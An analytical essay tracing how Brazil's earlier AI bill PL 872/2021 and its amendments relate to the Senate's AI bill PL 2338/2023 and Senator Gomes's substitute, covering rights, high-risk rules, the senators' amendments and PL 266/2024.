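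Everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk, has the right to know that they are dealing with AI, to privacy and data protection, and to the correction of unlawful or abusive bias. People affected by a high-risk system can also demand an explanation, contest the result and obtain human review. Algorithmic impact assessments set out measures to prevent, reduce or reverse a system's harmful effects.

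The data protection authority coordinates the SIA, the national system for AI governance, but the sector regulators in the system are not subordinate to it. FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?* puts the maximum fine at R$50 million or 2% of annual revenue. The page gives the wrong year for the Senate vote, but its R$50 million figure matches the jurists' draft. The approved bill also contains rules on civil liability, according to a summary by the law firm Dannemann, *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence bill by the Brazilian Senate* (2024).

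The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) notes that providers have few duties for systems that are not high-risk, generative or general-purpose. They must tell people when they are interacting with AI, protect their data and avoid discrimination. Other laws already require some of this.

### An admissions system under each text

Suppose that a university buys software that scores applicants and then admits those with the highest scores.

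Under PL 872/2021, the software would have had to make traceable decisions without discriminatory bias, allow human intervention and follow risk management standards. The bill did not specifically require the developer or the university to ensure this, and it named no authority to enforce these requirements. A rejected applicant would have had to rely on other laws, such as the data protection law, or persuade a court to apply article 4 directly.

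Pacheco's 2023 bill classed systems that determine access to education as high-risk. The developer would have had to classify the system before selling it. A rejected applicant could have asked for an explanation and then for human review. The explanation would have been due within 15 days, with one possible extension of another 15. A supervisory authority would have enforced these rules.

In the substitute, such software is high-risk only if it is a "determining factor" in selecting students, as it is here. The developer and the university each have governance duties that fit their role. Staff who supervise the software must be able to understand its results and intervene, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The applicant has the same rights to an explanation and human review, but the authority sets the deadlines. The SIA enforces the rules, probably with the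 education ministry as the sector regulator, and applicants can also go to court, individually or as a group.

The classification is less clear if the university combines the score with an interview. Slides on the website of the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house, include the questions of what "determining factor" means and which factors would count. If the score is not a determining factor, applicants have only the basic rights. Because the preliminary assessment is optional, the university could reach that conclusion without a formal assessment, unless an authority asked for one.

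### The ideas compared

The last column of the table shows whether each idea was among the foundations and principles of Pacheco's bill in May 2023.

| Idea in PL 872/2021 | In the substitute | Outcome | In the 2023 bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rights and democratic values | Foundation | Kept | Yes |
| Ethics | Principle of ethical and responsible use | Kept | No |
| Diversity | Foundation | Kept | Only as "plurality" |
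| Inclusive growth, sustainable development | Principle | Kept | Yes |
| Research and innovation | Foundations, simplified rules | Kept | Yes |
| Personal autonomy | Principle of self-determination and free choice | Kept | Yes |
| Digital education | Foundation on education and awareness | Kept | Yes |
| Privacy and personal data | Right for everyone affected | Made into a duty | Yes |
| Transparency | Right to know about the AI, explanation if high-risk | Made into a duty | Yes |
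| No discriminatory bias | Right to correction of unlawful or abusive bias | Made into a duty | Yes |
| Human intervention | Review and supervision if high-risk | Made into a duty | Yes |
| Traceable decisions | Auditability, explanation if high-risk | Made into a duty, reworded | Yes |
| Continuous risk management | Principle for all, impact assessment if high-risk | Made into a duty | Yes |
| Democratic scrutiny | Principle of participatory governance | Kept in part | No |
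| Lifestyle choices | Only general freedom of choice | Dropped | Only in general terms |
| Solidarity between peoples and generations | None | Dropped | No |
| Gradual adoption | None | Dropped | No |
| Tax incentives | None among the principles | Apparently dropped | No |

Several of the new duties are narrower than the principles in PL 872/2021. Article 4 of that bill required continuous risk management of every AI system, but the substitute's strict rules cover only high-risk ones. The substitute's ban on bias covers only unlawful or abusive discrimination, which partly addresses Dora Kaufman's 2021 objection that developers cannot eliminate bias completely.

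The substitute also limits human intervention. Under Pacheco's bill, anyone significantly affected by an AI decision could request human review, and a person had to make the final decision where life was at risk or the effects were hard to reverse. By November 2024, Gomes had confined these protections to high-risk systems and added disproportionate effort as a reason to forgo human supervision. PL 872/2021 guaranteed human intervention "whenever necessary", which under the substitute in effect depends on the level of risk.

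Pacheco's bill also listed the traceability of decisions as a principle, so that someone could be held responsible for them. The November substitute dropped that principle and instead calls for systems to be auditable in proportion to their risk. On this point, Pacheco's original bill was closer to PL 872/2021 than the substitute was, even though Gomes had the older bill to consider.

Gradual adoption is the only dropped idea whose removal Gomes explicitly endorsed. None of the twenty foundations and seventeen principles mentions solidarity between generations, though environmental protection and international cooperation overlap with it slightly. Only "free development of personality" and freedom of choice cover lifestyle choices. In his summary of the measures to encourage innovation, Gomes mentions flexible rules for new companies but no tax incentives.

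The substitute has only a weak counterpart to PL 872/2021's provision on democratic scrutiny, which required AI systems themselves to be open to control by the population. Article 3 of the substitute calls for transparent and participatory governance, and sector regulators must arrange for public participation in impact assessments, but only afterwards.

### Descent or a common source

The shared wording more likely comes from the OECD than from PL 872/2021. The OECD's first AI principle is "Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being", and Pacheco's bill has all three terms in that order, while PL 872/2021 has only the first two. The OECD also recommends traceability for decisions made during a system's life cycle. Pacheco's bill mentions the life cycle in its traceability principle, whereas PL 872/2021 refers only to "traceable decisions".

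PL 872/2021 included lifestyle choices, solidarity between generations and democratic scrutiny, which came from the Montreal Declaration. The foundations and principles of the 2023 bill covered these ideas only in general terms, if at all. This also suggests that the jurists did not work closely from PL 872/2021, since some of its more distinctive wording would probably have carried over if they had. They may, however, have read the bill and discarded those items as too vague.

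The ideas that Gomes added after 2023 are more likely to have come from PL 872/2021, because by then he was formally examining the bills together. These ideas include ethics, diversity and participatory governance. But diversity and participatory governance could equally have come from Valentim's PL 5691/2019, and in *Parecer*, his report of 7 June, Gomes (2024) found the demand for ethical AI throughout the bills.

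Two bills can have closely matching wording without one having borrowed from the other. The November substitute includes "valuing human work" among its foundations, and Valentim's PL 5051/2019 had the same phrase, but the drafters could have taken it from article 170 of Brazil's constitution.

An opinion piece on the website RedeGN argued that the most useful part of PL 872/2021 was its section on the role of government, including digital education. The piece suggested that the section could serve as a first draft for a wider discussion and noted that PL 2338/2023 had no equivalent. Gomes later added a guideline for government to encourage training and prepare people for the labour market, much like article 5 of PL 872/2021, but he credited it to an amendment to PL 2338/2023 by Senator Vanderlan Cardoso. PL 5051/2019 and PL 21/2020 also had guidelines for federal, state and municipal governments.

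So no idea in the substitute clearly came from Vital do Rêgo's own six articles. The influence of the amendments that other senators filed to his bill is better documented.

### The 17 amendments

Gomes discussed the amendments to PL 872/2021 in the same June report.

| Amendments | Proposal | Gomes's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 15 | Study effects on jobs before using AI; expand employment policies | Covered by a new section on work |
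| 2, 9 | Ban AI for spreading false news; no. 2 also covers intolerance and violence | Added to principles and specific rules |
| 16 | Promote innovation, preferably in small Brazilian firms | Covered by different criteria for small firms |
| 7, 11 | Delete gradual adoption | Covered |
| 3, 6, 8, 13, 14 | Revise objectives, define AI, improve quality of life, monitor risks, require explainable decisions | Covered |
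| 4, 5, 10, 12 | Introduce AI gradually in government; include people with disabilities; promote innovation; educate young people and adults | No individual response |
| 17 | Keep AI always auxiliary to human decisions and make the supervisor liable | Rejected |

An amendment that Gomes counted as covered was not necessarily the source of the text. He counted Weverton's amendment 6, which would have defined AI, as covered, but Pacheco's 2023 bill already had a definition. Gomes also wrote that amendment 17 was the only amendment on principles that he had not absorbed, but the substitute lacks the principle in amendment 4, which called for government to introduce AI gradually.

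None of the 17 amendments received a formal verdict of its own in June. Gomes thought only the amendments to PL 2338/2023 needed one, and his final recommendation lists only those.

The new section on work is some of the stronger evidence that the file of PL 872/2021 influenced the substitute. Pacheco's bill mentioned respect for labour rights, but Gomes added a separate section on reducing AI's negative effects on workers and increasing its benefits. He wrote that this followed the "logic" of amendments 1 and 15. Paulo Paim's amendment 1 went much further and would have required a study of the effects on jobs before anyone used AI in public or consumer services, and proof that society would benefit.

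Gomes later withdrew his support for other proposals on work. On 28 November he listed amendments 142 to 145 to PL 2338/2023, all by Mecias de Jesus, as partly accepted, and wrote that the text would encourage continuous training for workers. One of the four sought human review of algorithmic decisions that affect workers' rights. The bill's log shows that he no longer accepted any of them on 3 December. Amendment 53, which he had credited with the same training programmes, stayed on the list, so the training guideline may have survived.

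Something similar happened to the proposals on false news. In June, Gomes said he had added the bans from amendments 2 and 9 to the principles, along with specific rules on false news. By 28 November, the closest item among the foundations and principles was information integrity, which he had redefined to make clear that it served freedom of expression and could not justify censorship. The December deal then removed most of the specific rules.

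André Fernandes, director of a law and technology research institute in Recife, told Agência Brasil that the deal watered down the text. He thought the change might have little effect, because information integrity was still a foundation of the bill (as quoted by Brasil de Fato). That seems optimistic. A foundation can guide how courts and regulators read the law, but it does not ban anything by itself, and amendments 2 and 9 had proposed a ban.

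Help for small firms fared better. In amendment 16, Rogério Carvalho asked for active support, while Gomes offered lighter regulation. In its technical note on the bill, CGI.br found that the text repeatedly calls for simplified duties for small companies, startups and research institutions, even when their systems are high-risk.

Two senators, Rose de Freitas and Weverton, filed the amendments to delete gradual adoption. Weverton proposed the deletion in amendment 7, but he may only have wanted to move the provision, because his amendment 4 put gradual introduction into the opening of the same article. Gomes supported the deletion, which the software companies' association Abes had wanted in 2021.

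### Why Gomes rejected amendment 17

Styvenson Valentim's amendment 17 repeated a rule from his PL 5051/2019 that AI must be auxiliary to human decisions. Gomes objected that the purpose of many AI systems is to act without supervision. For example, a digital camera that adjusts its own settings lets an amateur take photos that would otherwise require expertise, and communications equipment and electrical protection systems have to react faster than a person can. Gomes therefore strengthened human supervision and review but refused to apply the rule in every context.

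He gave no separate reason for rejecting the second half of the amendment, which would have made the supervisor liable for damage. At that stage his substitute relied on the general liability rules in the civil and consumer codes.

In November, Gomes also rejected the opposite idea, that human supervision should be enough to take AI used in the justice system off the high-risk list. He argued that supervisors can trust the AI's results too much and that supervision does not necessarily reduce the risk.

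### PL 266/2024 on doctors, lawyers and judges

Vital do Rêgo's second bill, PL 266/2024, was much more specific than his first. It would have allowed doctors to use AI as an aid, but treated its use without a doctor's supervision as the illegal practice of medicine. It would also have allowed lawyers to use AI, and created a new crime for anyone outside the bar who used it to do work reserved to lawyers. A ruling prepared with AI would have been void unless a judge reviewed it. The bill left regulation to the Federal Council of Medicine for doctors and to the bar association's federal council for lawyers.

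Gomes wrote that he had "incorporated and expanded" this proposal by strengthening sector regulators and creating the SIA. His changes and the proposal share only the idea that a specialised body should regulate AI in its own field. Even this similarity is weak, because the November substitute defines sector authorities as federal executive bodies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the bar association is not part of the public administration, and the courts are a separate branch of government.

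The new crime had little chance of inclusion, since Gomes rejected other criminal provisions on the ground that the substitute dealt only with civil law. The substitute's right to human review of high-risk systems partly matches the rule for judges. But the person affected has to exercise that right, whereas PL 266/2024 would have required a judge to review every AI-assisted ruling.
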